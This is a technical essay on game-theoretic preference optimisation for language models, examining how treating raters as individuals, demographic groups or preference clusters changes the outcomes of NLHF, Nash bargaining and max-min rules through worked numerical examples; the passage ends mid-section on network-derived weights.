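# Who counts as a player: individual raters, demographic groups or inferred preference clusters in game-theoretic preference optimisation

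## The game, and where human raters enter it

Game-theoretic preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on human judgements that conflict. The judgements come from raters, people who read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train the model to give more of the responses people like. Among thousands of raters, some will want a blunt answer where others want a cautious one, and the same model has to serve them all. These methods handle the conflict by using tools from game theory and the study of voting and bargaining to compute an equilibrium, a bargaining solution or a worst-case optimum.

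Each calculation uses a list of parties, which are units whose preferences enter separately. The parties may be individual raters, demographic groups, or clusters of like-minded raters that an algorithm finds in the data. Researchers often call them "players", which is confusing because the best-known method of game-theoretic preference optimisation is a game whose players are not people. Tracing a comparison from the rater's click to the trained model shows where people enter.

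### From comparisons to a preference kernel

The raw material is a list of triples: a prompt, the response a rater chose and the response the rater rejected. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a function r that attaches a number to each response, and then train the language model towards responses with high numbers. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which sets the probability of choosing y over y' at

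exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))).

The probability that y is preferred depends only on the difference in reward. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 73 per cent, and 6 gives 99.8 per cent. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reads this probability as the fraction of individuals who prefer y, so the model represents a population that splits 73 to 27 in the same way as a single rater who prefers y 73 per cent of the time.

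Giving each response a single number also rules out cyclic preferences, but a group's majority preferences can easily form a cycle even when each member is consistent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example, using favourite colours. Ana ranks red over blue over green, Bob ranks green over red over blue, and Carla ranks blue over green over red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. No assignment of rewards to the colours can reproduce all three majorities.

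Their other example has no cycle and is more troubling. Two of five people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that wins every head-to-head majority vote. RLHF nevertheless favours red, because Bradley-Terry reward fitting ranks responses as the Borda count does, where a response earns a point each time a voter places it above a rival. Maura-Rivero and colleagues take this result from an earlier proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. If green is removed, blue wins, even though nobody's preference between red and blue has changed.

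The alternative is to keep the comparisons themselves. A preference kernel is a table P(y, y') giving the probability that response y is preferred to response y', with P(y, y') + P(y', y) = 1. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret each entry as the chance that a randomly chosen human prefers y. If rater i has the kernel Pᵢ and is chosen with probability wᵢ, the population's kernel is the weighted average of the Pᵢ. In practice the weights depend on who supplied the comparisons, and a rater who labelled five hundred pairs influences the fitted table more than one who labelled five, unless the developer corrects for it.

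### A game between two copies of the policy

A language model with a fixed prompt is a probability distribution over responses, called a policy. Munos and colleagues set up a game between two policies, π and π'. Each produces a response, and the kernel gives the chance that the first response wins. The first player's payoff is that chance averaged over both policies' responses, and the second player's payoff is one minus that average. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains towards the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. The game is symmetric, so both players can use the same policy at equilibrium, and the developer deploys that policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the learning problem to slightly earlier work by Wang and colleagues.

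So the two players are copies of the model. Raters have no strategy or payoff in this game, and its Nash equilibrium is not a compromise between raters with opposed interests. Their choices enter only through the kernel, where they are already averaged. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out a recipe for NLHF whose inputs are a set of prompts and the same triples that RLHF uses, with no record of who made each choice. A developer can fit the kernel by maximum likelihood and solve the game without knowing how many people produced the triples.

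In practice the game includes a penalty for straying from a reference policy, usually the model before preference training. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Write R(y; p) for the chance that y beats a response drawn from the policy p. Then, as Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, states it, the equilibrium policy satisfies

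p(y) ∝ ref(y) · exp(R(y; p) / β).

The equation multiplies the reference probability of y by a factor that grows with how often y beats the policy's own output, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. The policy p appears on both sides because raising the probability of one response changes what every response is compared against. The solution is the policy that this operation leaves unchanged.

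At the equilibrium p, switching to a rival policy q brings no gain, so q's win rate against p is at most 1/2 plus β times q's divergence from the reference. That divergence never exceeds log(1/m), where m is the smallest probability that the reference gives to any response. As β goes to zero, the excess over 1/2 therefore disappears, and the limit of p is a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats more than half the time.

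For a real language model, the bound can be loose. A response with a reference probability of one in a million has a log term of about 14, so with β = 0.01 the bound allows it to win up to 64 per cent of the time. The claim that NLHF computes a maximal lottery holds for the game without the penalty.

In the example of the five people and their colours, the regularisation constant β determines whether the same raters with the same weights get blue, the majority's colour, or red, the Borda count's. Suppose the reference gives each colour one third. Solving the fixed-point equation for their kernel gives blue 64 per cent, red 31 and green 5 at β = 0.1, and gives blue more than 99.9 per cent at β = 0.01. Above roughly β = 0.43, red is ahead because the policy still produces green often enough for red's easy wins over it to count.

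Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that the maximal lottery is the right target for alignment because it puts all the probability on a Condorcet winner when there is one, adding irrelevant options does not change it, and it needs only pairwise data. They also show that indifferent raters can pick at random without changing NLHF's target. To test the argument, they generated 2,048 synthetic comparisons and trained copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with 2 billion parameters. On the five-person population, RLHF put nearly all its probability on red, and a self-play method from the NLHF family put nearly all of it on blue. On the cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, RLHF settled on green, though nothing in the data favoured it, while self-play gave each colour about a third of the probability. These results confirm the mathematics, but they come from toy populations with one-word answers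 and are weak evidence about longer answers such as essays.

Munos and colleagues present diversity as an advantage of NLHF, but their example shows that it represents minorities in an odd way. The example is again a cycle. Three types of people each hold one firm opinion and are otherwise indifferent: type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. With equal numbers, the equilibrium is an even three-way mixture. If type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the others share the rest equally, y₁ and y₂ each get 1/3 + ε/2 and y₃ gets 1/3 − ε. The mixture changes smoothly with ε, whereas the RLHF solution jumps from y₁ to y₂ as ε changes sign. But when type 1 shrinks, y₃ loses probability even though type 1 has no opinion about it, because each response's probability depends on the margin between the other two rather than on how many people like it.

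The minority fares worse when there is no cycle. Suppose a fraction s of raters prefer the first of two responses. The maximal lottery gives the first response all the probability as soon as s passes one half. With the penalty and a reference that gives both responses equal probability, the odds of the first response to the second are exp((s − 1/2)/β). If 60 per cent of raters prefer the first response, it therefore gets 73 per cent of the probability at β = 0.1 and 88 per cent at β = 0.05. The minority's response keeps some probability because the reference contained it, and β determines how much. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that no smooth and learnable transformation of the kernel, used as the payoff, guarantees a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target policy, such as one that fully reflects the diversity of opinion.

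*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects to the game itself, arguing that an equilibrium against an adversarial opponent is a pessimistic objective and that fine-tuning a generative model may not require such pessimism. The objection has some force, since no adversary confronts the deployed model with rival answers. But the opponent guards against training the model towards a response that most people would reject in favour of another.

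Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, computes the equilibrium without training a separate opponent. The current policy generates one response, and a blend of the current policy and the reference policy generates the other. The fitted kernel estimates the probability that the first response wins, which becomes the reward for the next update. On a text-summarisation task, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge, one version of the method beat the RLHF baseline in about 60 per cent of comparisons. Munos and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of superiority, because the two pipelines used different fitted models.

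### Three ways for people to become parties

If NLHF has no human players, human parties must enter by some other route. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the literature into three categories, each with a different role for people: two-player contests between policies, welfare and bargaining objectives (classed as "non-game"), and games in which the parties themselves act strategically.

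When the players are policies, human raters enter the game through a single preference kernel, a weighted average of their comparisons that sets the payoffs. Doubling a group's weight makes its comparisons count twice in that average, which changes the payoffs but nothing else about the game.

Welfare and bargaining rules represent people by utilities, where Uᵢ(π) measures how well a policy π serves party i. Uᵢ could be a reward model fitted to that party's comparisons alone. The developer then picks the one policy that maximises some function of all the Uᵢ. The utilitarian rule maximises their sum, while the max-min rule makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. Nash bargaining maximises the product of the parties' gains over a fallback, which for two parties is (U₁ − d₁)(U₂ − d₂), where dᵢ is what party i gets if bargaining fails. For a language model, the reference policy is a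 natural fallback, but others are possible. The Nash bargaining solution is a formula for choosing one joint outcome, whereas a Nash equilibrium is a stability condition for players who each choose their own strategy.

A small example shows how much these rules can differ. Party 1 gets 10 units of utility from response A and none from B. Party 2 gets 1 unit from B and none from A. Both fallbacks are zero, and the policy can answer A with any probability. The last column repeats the calculation with party 1's utility rescaled so that A is worth 1 unit.

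| Rule | What it maximises | Share of A | Share of A after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | U₁ + U₂ | 100% | any share (a tie) |
| Nash bargaining | (U₁ − d₁)(U₂ − d₂) | 50% | 50% |
| Max-min | the smaller of U₁ and U₂ | 9% | 50% |

The last two columns show the same preferences in different units. Only Nash bargaining is unaffected by the change, a property called scale invariance. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) lists this among the four axioms that characterise the solution, along with symmetry, Pareto efficiency (no other policy helps one party without hurting another) and independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) notes that the utilitarian sum assumes that utilities can be compared between parties. Max-min also needs comparable units, because it depends on identifying who is worst off. But if party 1 really does care ten times as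 much, Nash bargaining cannot take that into account.

The choice of rule does not make the learning problem easier. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) gives a procedure that estimates a reward for each party from a fixed dataset, then puts the estimates into the Nash, utilitarian or egalitarian (max-min) formula. The utilitarian and max-min versions have the same statistical rate as the Nash version but apply different social criteria.

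Whether people enter as weights or as utilities can change the winner on identical data. Vojnović constructs an example with three models, each trained on its own annotators' preferences. One has a quarter of the influence and rates y₀ six points above y₁. The other two have three eighths each and rate y₁ one point above y₀. Adding the weighted rewards makes y₀ the winner, with 1.5 (0.25 × 6) against 0.75 (0.75 × 1). The kernel instead measures how far each preference's win probability exceeds an even chance, which limits even the strongest preference to 0.5. The strong preference then contributes about 0.13 (0.25 × 0.5) and the two mild ones together about 0.17 (0.75 × 0.23), so y₁ wins.

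The remaining role is that of strategic reporter, the only one in which people are players in the full sense. A rater, group or institution in this role knows that its reports will shape the model and chooses them accordingly. Cai and colleagues treat the problem as one of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules under which people benefit from being honest. NLHF and the welfare rules, as defined above, treat every reported preference as honest. Whether people have reason to distort their answers depends partly on how the developer has grouped them.

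### More players, but still policies

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, that real alignment involves a mixture of annotators, criteria and reward models, and that a single opponent is a bottleneck. Their game therefore has n players, but the players are policies, not raters. Each policy tries to win comparisons against the other n − 1 while staying close to a reference policy.

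All n players are policies. In the basic version they share one preference oracle, which is Wu and colleagues' term for whatever supplies the comparison probabilities, so the game is symmetric and all players use the same policy at equilibrium. Wu and colleagues give convergence guarantees for this version. In the practical algorithm, the opponents are earlier checkpoints of the model in training. Adding such opponents may well steady the training, and the score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 54.3 with two players to 57.3 with three, then barely moved with four. But it adds no new human preferences, because the oracle stays the same. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) defines another game of this type, with k + 1 players, who also choose policies and share one policy at a symmetric equilibrium.

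The heterogeneous version comes closer. Each player has its own oracle, so in principle each oracle could represent the preferences of a different group of raters. The game is then general-sum, meaning that one player's gain need not be another's loss, and it lacks the symmetry that the earlier guarantees relied on. Wu and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of convergence to an equilibrium here. The algorithm also returns n policies, one for each oracle. A developer who needs a single model for everyone still has to pick one or combine them, and the method has no rule for doing so.

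Wu and colleagues used three off-the-shelf reward models as the heterogeneous sources, rather than groups of people, to avoid the cost of human annotation. The reward models were ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward-V2 and Athene-RM-8B, and training started from Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter open model. The three resulting policies scored 57.6, 56.0 and 59.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 56.1 for the strongest two-player baseline and 57.3 for the version with one shared oracle. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended requests, all three beat that baseline but fell short of the shared-oracle version. A single judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, produced these scores. Although the abstract refers to "heterogeneous annotator conditions", the results suggest only that training against several reward models can improve a general-purpose score. They don't show whether the method would better serve raters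 with distinct views.

Making people the parties requires partitioning the raters. The finest partition treats every rater as a party, which requires a record of who made which comparison and, usually, some way to fill in the many comparisons each person never made. A coarser one uses demographic groups that the developer defines in advance, such as age bands, countries or religions, and requires raters to state where they belong. In the third option, an algorithm groups raters with similar judgements into preference clusters without using demographic labels, and the developer decides how many clusters to look for and how much weight each should have.

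## When regrouping the same raters changes the policy

How a developer groups the same hundred raters into parties often makes no difference in NLHF. If each party's preference kernel is the average of its members' kernels, and each party's weight is its share of the raters, every partition gives the same pooled kernel and therefore the same equilibrium. Regrouping can change the equilibrium only if at least one of these conditions fails.

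### Why averaging makes the groups disappear

Suppose there are n raters, rater i has the kernel Pᵢ, and party k contains nₖ raters. The party's kernel is the average

Qₖ = (1/nₖ) · (sum of Pᵢ over the members of party k).

Population-share weights multiply Qₖ by nₖ/n. The two nₖ cancel, which leaves each member with a weight of 1/n. Adding up the parties gives

P = (1/n) · (sum of Pᵢ over all raters),

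and nothing in this formula refers to the partition. One party of a hundred, a hundred parties of one and any arrangement in between produce the same table. The NLHF equilibrium depends only on that table, the reference policy and β, so it stays the same too. The argument also covers raters with unequal weights, as long as a party's weight is the total of its members' weights and its kernel averages them in the same proportions.

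The maximal lottery's winner-take-all behaviour doesn't affect the argument, because the averaging comes first and the non-linear step uses only the average.

Any other method that uses only the pooled kernel has the same property. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) proposes a game in which one policy, the Leader, commits to a response and another, the Follower, sees that response and answers it. In the paper's illustration, the kernel is again a share-weighted average, so splitting one type of annotator into two with the same opinions leaves both policies unchanged. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines the maximal lottery from counts of wins and losses without rater labels, so partitioning the raters cannot change it.

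Regrouping can therefore change the policy only if a condition of the proof fails. The parties' weights may differ from their population shares. A party may use a method other than averaging to combine its members' preferences, such as a majority vote. Or the rule may apply a non-linear function to each party before combining them, as Nash bargaining and the max-min rule do.

Weighting is harder in real datasets because few raters compare every pair. Suppose that all 70 raters in one group compare a pair and 50 prefer response A, while only 6 of the 30 raters in another group compare it and 2 prefer A. Pooling the raw comparisons gives A a win rate of 52/76, or 0.68. Computing each group's win rate first and weighting it by the group's size gives 0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.60. The partition changes the result because raw pooling weights the groups by their number of comparisons, while the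 grouped calculation weights them by their number of raters. This correction depends on the assumption that the six raters resemble the other 24 in their group.

### One hundred raters, four partitions

Suppose 100 raters each compare two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. Sixty always prefer A and 40 always prefer B. On unrelated prompts, the 40 split 25 to 15 over, say, whether answers should use bullet points. The raters also belong to two demographic groups. In group X, 50 prefer A and 20 prefer B, and in group Y, 10 prefer A and 20 prefer B.

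A developer could define the parties as individual raters, two clusters (the 60 and the 40), three clusters (the 60, the 25 and the 15), or the demographic groups. If preferences are averaged within each party and parties are weighted by population share, P(A over B) is 0.60 in all four cases, so NLHF with a uniform reference and β = 0.1 gives A a probability of 0.73 in each.

In the table, all parties have equal weight, and the last three columns give the probability of A under each rule. For the two welfare rules, a rater's utility is 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other, a party's utility is the average over its members, and the fallback is zero.

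| Parties (raters for A / for B) | P(A over B) | NLHF, β = 0.1 | Nash bargaining | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 individuals | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Two clusters: 60/0, 0/40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three clusters: 60/0, 0/25, 0/15 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Groups X and Y: 50/20, 10/20 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The move from two clusters to three is the most worrying, because a disagreement about bullet points, which has nothing to do with A or B, lowers A's probability in the policy from 0.50 to 0.16. When each cluster is unanimous and all have equal weight, P(A over B) is the share of clusters that prefer A. The side that is more divided on other subjects therefore gets more clusters and more weight. If the 60 had split in two instead, A would have had 0.67 in the kernel and 0.84 in the policy.

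With K parties of equal weight, a rater in party k of size nₖ has an effective weight of 1/(K·nₖ) instead of 1/n. In the three-cluster partition, each rater in the cluster of 60 has a weight of 1/180, and each rater in the cluster of 15 has 1/45, four times as much. In the extreme case, one rater forms one party and the other 99 form the second. P(A over B) then rises to 0.80 if the lone rater prefers A and falls to 0.30 if the lone rater prefers B.

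But equal-party weights don't always change the kernel. The entry under population-share weights exceeds the entry under equal weights by the sum, over all parties, of (nₖ/n − 1/K) times party k's support for A. For X and Y this is 0.2 × 0.714 − 0.2 × 0.333, or 0.076, which is the gap between 0.600 and 0.524. The gap is zero if the parties are the same size or if they all support A to the same degree. More generally, the two entries differ only when a party's size is correlated with its support for A.

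How much that difference affects the trained model depends on β. Moving from individuals to three clusters lowers the probability of A from 0.73 to 0.16 at β = 0.1 and from 0.88 to 0.03 at β = 0.05. At β = 1 it falls only from 0.52 to 0.46, because the strong penalty keeps the policy close to its reference. A developer who tests a partition at a high β could conclude that the choice of partition hardly matters, then find that it does at a lower β.

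With more than two responses, reweighting can also change NLHF's answer from a mixture of responses to a single one. Suppose that Ana, Bob and Carla, whose colour rankings form a cycle, each represent a third of the raters. With these equal weights, the maximal lottery is an even mixture of the three colours. Now suppose that a clustering algorithm splits Ana's third, who rank red first, into three clusters. If every cluster counts equally, Ana's type has three fifths of the weight. Red then beats blue with a probability of 0.8 and green with a probability of 0.6, so the maximal lottery always chooses red, even though no rater has changed an opinion.

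Population-share weights also come with a guarantee. Gölz and colleagues measure an alignment method by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the policy the method produces. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, in which a parameter sets how sharply utility differences affect choices. If that parameter is 5, the distortion of NLHF is about 2.5, so users get at least 39 per cent of the best achievable average. No method that uses one comparison per user can guarantee more. This average is taken over the population that supplied the comparisons. A developer who switches to equal-party weights gets the same guarantee for a different average, in which a member of a small party counts for more than a member of a large one.

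### Max-min and the composition of parties

The max-min column doesn't change, but this is specific to the example. Max-min ignores weights, so splitting the 40 into 25 and 15 only adds a party with the same utility as an existing one. This makes max-min immune to the bullet-point problem. The result does depend on whether any party has a majority for B.

At an even mixture of A and B, every party has a utility of 0.5, whatever its composition. If one party leans towards A and another towards B, moving the mixture in either direction pushes one of them below 0.5, so max-min still gives A a probability of 0.50. If both demographic groups instead split 60 to 40 in favour of A, for instance 42 to 28 in X and 18 to 12 in Y, both groups' utility rises with the probability of A, and max-min sets that probability to 1. The worst-off party then has a utility of 0.60, but 40 raters never get the response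 they want. If the parties are individual raters, max-min gives A a probability of 0.50 on the same data.

A small regrouping can change the policy abruptly. If Y has 14 raters for A and 16 for B, the answer is 0.50. If two of Y's B raters are then swapped for two of X's A raters, both groups have a majority for A and the answer is 1. Merging parties never lowers the utility of the worst-off party, because the average of two utilities is never below the smaller one. A coarse partition therefore makes the max-min score look better while protecting fewer people. How well the rule protects people depends on whether the partition separates those who disagree, which clusters do by construction and demographic groups may not.

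### Voting inside a party

Even with population-share weights, regrouping the same raters can change the policy if a group's kernel is something other than its members' average. Suppose 100 raters, 60 for A and 40 for B, fall into three groups. Two groups each have 16 raters for A and 17 for B, and the third has 28 for A and 6 for B. A developer who reduces each group to its majority choice records B, B and A. Weighted by group size, the pooled kernel is 0.34 in favour of A, and NLHF at β = 0.1 gives A a probability of 0.17, compared with 0.73 when each group's kernel is its members' average.

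The same thing happens in an indirect election. Raters in a narrow minority inside a group have no effect on the final count, and neither do the surplus raters in a large majority. With many groups, just over a quarter of the raters can determine the result, because they need only a bare majority in a bare majority of the groups. The problem is worse for demographic groups than for well-separated clusters, because a unanimous cluster has no minority whose votes are lost. If the clusters in the example were the 60 and the 40, voting inside them would change nothing.

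Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward to each party and averaging the rewards is a milder version of the same thing. The fitted reward difference between two responses is the log-odds, which is log(50/20) = 0.92 for X and log(10/20) = −0.69 for Y. The weighted average is 0.43, which converts to a win rate of 0.607, close to the 0.60 from averaging the kernels. But log-odds grow quickly in magnitude as a cluster nears unanimity. If one cluster splits 59 to 1 for A and the other splits 39 to 1 for B, the same procedure gives a win rate of 0.73, although 60 of the 100 raters still prefer A. Vojnović's three-model example, in which summed rewards and averaged comparisons pick opposite winners, has the same cause.

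The result also changes if the developer trains a policy for each group and then mixes the policies, instead of pooling the groups first. At β = 0.1, NLHF gives A a probability of 0.90 on X alone and 0.16 on Y alone. Choosing between these two policies at random, in proportion to the groups' sizes, gives A a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.73 from pooling first. The difference is much larger without the KL penalty, where pooling first gives 1 and mixing gives 0.70. Neither procedure is a mistake, but they answer different questions, and readers can't tell from the phrase "weights groups by population" which one the developer used.

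### Bargaining and copies of a party

Nash bargaining multiplies the parties' gains, so it isn't based on a pooled kernel. Weighting each party by its population share can make the result independent of how raters are grouped, depending on how alike the members of each party are.

The classic result is from Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*. Kalai characterised the solutions that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry, the equal treatment of parties in identical positions, and showed that they are precisely those that arise from symmetric Nash solutions through replication. The algebra is simple in the example. Let p be the probability of A. Sixty raters with utility p and forty with utility 1 − p have the product

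p⁶⁰ · (1 − p)⁴⁰,

which is largest at p = 0.60. The same expression describes two parties with exponents of 60 and 40. A party with a larger exponent is mathematically the same as a party with more identical copies at the table.

So the two-cluster partition gives 0.50 only because equal weights discard the number of copies. With exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, it gives 0.60. The three-cluster partition with exponents of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 also gives 0.60, because the last two clusters have the same utility and their exponents add up to 0.4. Kalai's result concerns two-person problems, but this step works for any number of parties.

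Groups X and Y are different, since neither is a set of copies. Their utilities are

U(X) = 2/7 + 3p/7 and U(Y) = 2/3 − p/3.

With equal exponents, the product is largest at p = 2/3. With population-share exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, it increases all the way to p = 1. The attempted correction for group size therefore moves the policy further from the p = 0.60 that the individual raters would reach.

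This happens because each group's utility is an average over its members. If the model never answers B, X still has a utility of 0.71 and Y a utility of 0.33, so the product is well above zero. When raters bargain individually, the same policy leaves 40 of them with a utility of zero, which makes the product zero. Averaging inside a group therefore removes the protection for minorities that makes Nash bargaining attractive. If all 100 raters form one group, the rule maximises average utility and gives A a probability of 1.

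Alternatively, each rater's own utility can enter the product, with an exponent equal to the party's weight divided by its number of members. The next table shows the probability of A under Nash bargaining for both ways of building a party and both sets of weights.

| Parties | Average inside, equal weights | Average inside, population shares | Product inside, equal weights | Product inside, population shares |
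|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 individuals | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two clusters | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Three clusters | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Groups X and Y | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Only the last column is constant. The reason parallels the argument about kernels. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over raters and the group sizes cancel, so the result does not depend on the partition. This holds only because the aggregation step within groups matches the one across them.

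The choice of fallback can hide the effect of regrouping. These figures set the fallback utility to zero for everyone, but a uniform reference policy would give each rater, and so each party, a utility of 0.5. Raters for A then gain only if p is above 0.5 and raters for B only if it is below, so p = 0.5 is the only policy that leaves everyone at least as well off as the fallback. All four partitions therefore give 0.50, whatever the weights. But if both demographic groups were split 60 to 40 in favour of A, both would gain from more A and p would rise to 1, as it does under max-min. Bargaining over many prompts at once would also allow trades between parties that are impossible with a single disputed prompt.

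### The joint-bargaining paradox

Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* gives an example from economics in which two bargainers get less by merging. Three players divide a sum of money and get nothing unless all agree. Player 1's utility is the amount received, while players 2 and 3 each value an amount x at √x. The Nash solution gives player 1 half and the other two a quarter each. If a single player with the same square-root utility represents the pair, that player gets a third, compared with the half that players 2 and 3 received in total when bargaining separately.

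John Harsanyi described this effect in 1977, and it is called the joint-bargaining paradox or Harsanyi paradox. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues write in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure* that someone can be worse off bargaining as a member of a coalition than bargaining alone. Kalai's result helps explain this, because two players who merge give up one of their two factors in the product.

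The effect can be severe in the example of the 100 raters. Suppose an algorithm groups the 60 into one cluster because they are similar, but leaves each of the 40 as a separate party because they have little in common on other prompts. With equal weights, the product is p · (1 − p)⁴⁰, and the probability of A falls from 0.60 to 1/41, about 2 per cent, because the 60 now count as one party out of 41.

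Chae and Heidhues (2004), in *A group bargaining solution*, accept the paradox. Their solution is a Nash solution both within groups and across them. In a pure bargaining situation, where everyone must agree, members of a group can do worse than they would alone. In other situations, they can do better by bargaining as a group. Their working paper, *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treats a coalition as an institutional player whose preferences aggregate those of its members, which is close to what a developer does when building a party from raters.

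*A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) gives the formula. Its solution maximises the product of the players' gains, each raised to the power 1/cᵢ, where cᵢ is the number of members in player i's group. Every group therefore has the same total exponent, split equally among its members. This is the column above with a product within each group and equal group weights, which gives 0.52 for X and Y.

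Bergantiños and colleagues prove that this formula is the only solution that satisfies Nash's axioms other than symmetry together with two further axioms. The first requires symmetric members of a group to be treated equally. The second, which they call coalitional symmetry, requires every group to receive the same total when the problem is simply to divide one unit of utility. The ordinary Nash solution, which treats each individual as a party, satisfies all of these axioms except coalitional symmetry, so the choice between counting raters and counting groups depends only on whether one accepts that axiom.

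Chae and Heidhues use an axiom under which a group of identical people can send one representative, and each member should receive what the representative would receive bargaining alone on the group's behalf. This is sensible for a trade union with a single negotiator, but when an algorithm has grouped 60 raters because they gave similar answers, it means that 59 of them add nothing to the case for A beyond what one does. Anyone who thinks they do add something should reject the axiom, and with it equal-party weights for clusters.

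The formula can also be interpreted in terms of who gets to propose an outcome. Bergantiños and colleagues describe a procedure that picks a group at random, with equal probability, and then picks one of its members to make a proposal. If anyone rejects it, the procedure either starts again or, with some probability, ends in disagreement. As the risk of disagreement shrinks, the equilibrium approaches the formula with exponents of 1/cᵢ. Under the three-cluster partition, a rater in the cluster of 60 would propose once in 180 rounds on average, compared with once in 45 for a rater in the cluster of 15. In *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions*, Vidal-Puga changes a related procedure so that every player has the same chance to propose, regardless of group. The paradox disappears in the example he applies it to.

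In *Bargaining among groups*, Chae and Moulin (2010) use a consistency axiom and a few other conditions to derive a family of solutions in which a group with c members has bargaining power proportional to c to the power α, for some constant α of zero or more. Setting α = 0 gives equal-party weights, and α = 1 gives population shares. Values between 0 and 1 give compromises that a developer might find appealing, such as weights proportional to the square root of a cluster's size.

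When square-root weights are used as exponents in the example, A has a probability of 0.55 with two clusters and 0.47 with three. The split over bullet points still changes which response is ahead, though the effect is smaller than before. With α = 2, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.81, so splitting harms the side that splits. Only α = 1 is neutral, because a cluster of 40 has the same power as clusters of 25 and 15 combined only if power is proportional to size. If a developer gives small clusters more weight than their share of raters, the boundaries between clusters will affect the policy.

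Bergantiños and colleagues consider the paradox less relevant when coalitions are fixed and nobody can leave, as when countries made up of local governments negotiate over greenhouse gas emissions. Raters are usually in that position, since the developer or an algorithm assigns them to parties and they cannot withdraw to bargain alone. The paradox is then less useful for predicting who will form a coalition, but it still supports a fairness objection, because the people in the large cluster did not choose the arrangement that reduces their influence.

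Imai objects instead that the paradox depends on a coalition having to act as a single player. In an earlier model by Imai and Watanabe, players with linear utilities can sign contracts to share their payoffs but still act individually, and forming a coalition does not change the division. With the square-root utilities, a suitable contract can raise the pair's total to two thirds, because it makes one of them bargain as toughly as someone with a linear utility. The analogy with raters is weak, since raters in a cluster don't sign contracts. But the result suggests that the utility function a developer assigns to a party can matter as much as the party's weight.

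### When the parties already agree

Even the weights are irrelevant to NLHF when separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery over options, because their union then chooses it too. This property is called population-consistency. As Vojnović notes, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved in 2016 that maximal lotteries are the only rule for turning preferences into a distribution over options that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency, an axiom about near-duplicate options.

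Population-consistency follows from the definition of a maximal lottery. Suppose the lottery p is maximal for the kernels of both groups. Then p wins at least half the time against any rival distribution under each kernel. The same holds under any weighted average of the two kernels, so p is also maximal for the combined population.

The same is true with the KL penalty. At equilibrium, the win rate of each response y against p equals β · log(p(y)/ref(y)) plus a constant. If this holds for both groups with the same p, β and reference, averaging the two equations gives the same condition for the average kernel, so p is also its equilibrium.

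A developer can therefore test whether the weights among parties matter by training NLHF separately on each party's comparisons. If every run reaches the same policy, no choice of weights among those parties can change the result. For example, when both demographic groups are split 60 to 40, each has its equilibrium at 0.73, and so does every mixture of them.

The axiom is much weaker than the averaging argument because it applies only when the parties agree. It therefore has no consequence for X and Y, whose separate equilibria are 0.90 and 0.16. Parties that agree under one partition may also disagree under another. Regrouping those two 60/40 groups into a cluster of 60 and a cluster of 40 puts the parties in complete conflict again. Population-consistency is a reason to trust NLHF when a partition is harmless, but it doesn't help in choosing a partition when it isn't.

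### Weights that come from a network

So far the developer has set the weights on purpose. They can also arise unintentionally when several models learn from one another, for example when hospitals each train a model on their own staff's preferences and share the models but not the data. Vojnović studies this case. Each agent is a model with its own preference kernel, and in each round it moves towards responses its kernel favours, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Each agent also observes the others and divides its attention among them and itself.

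The outcome depends on what an agent uses as its reference. If the reference is an average of the policies the agent observes, the network as a whole implements a single rule, in which agent v has the weight

πᵥ / βᵥ.

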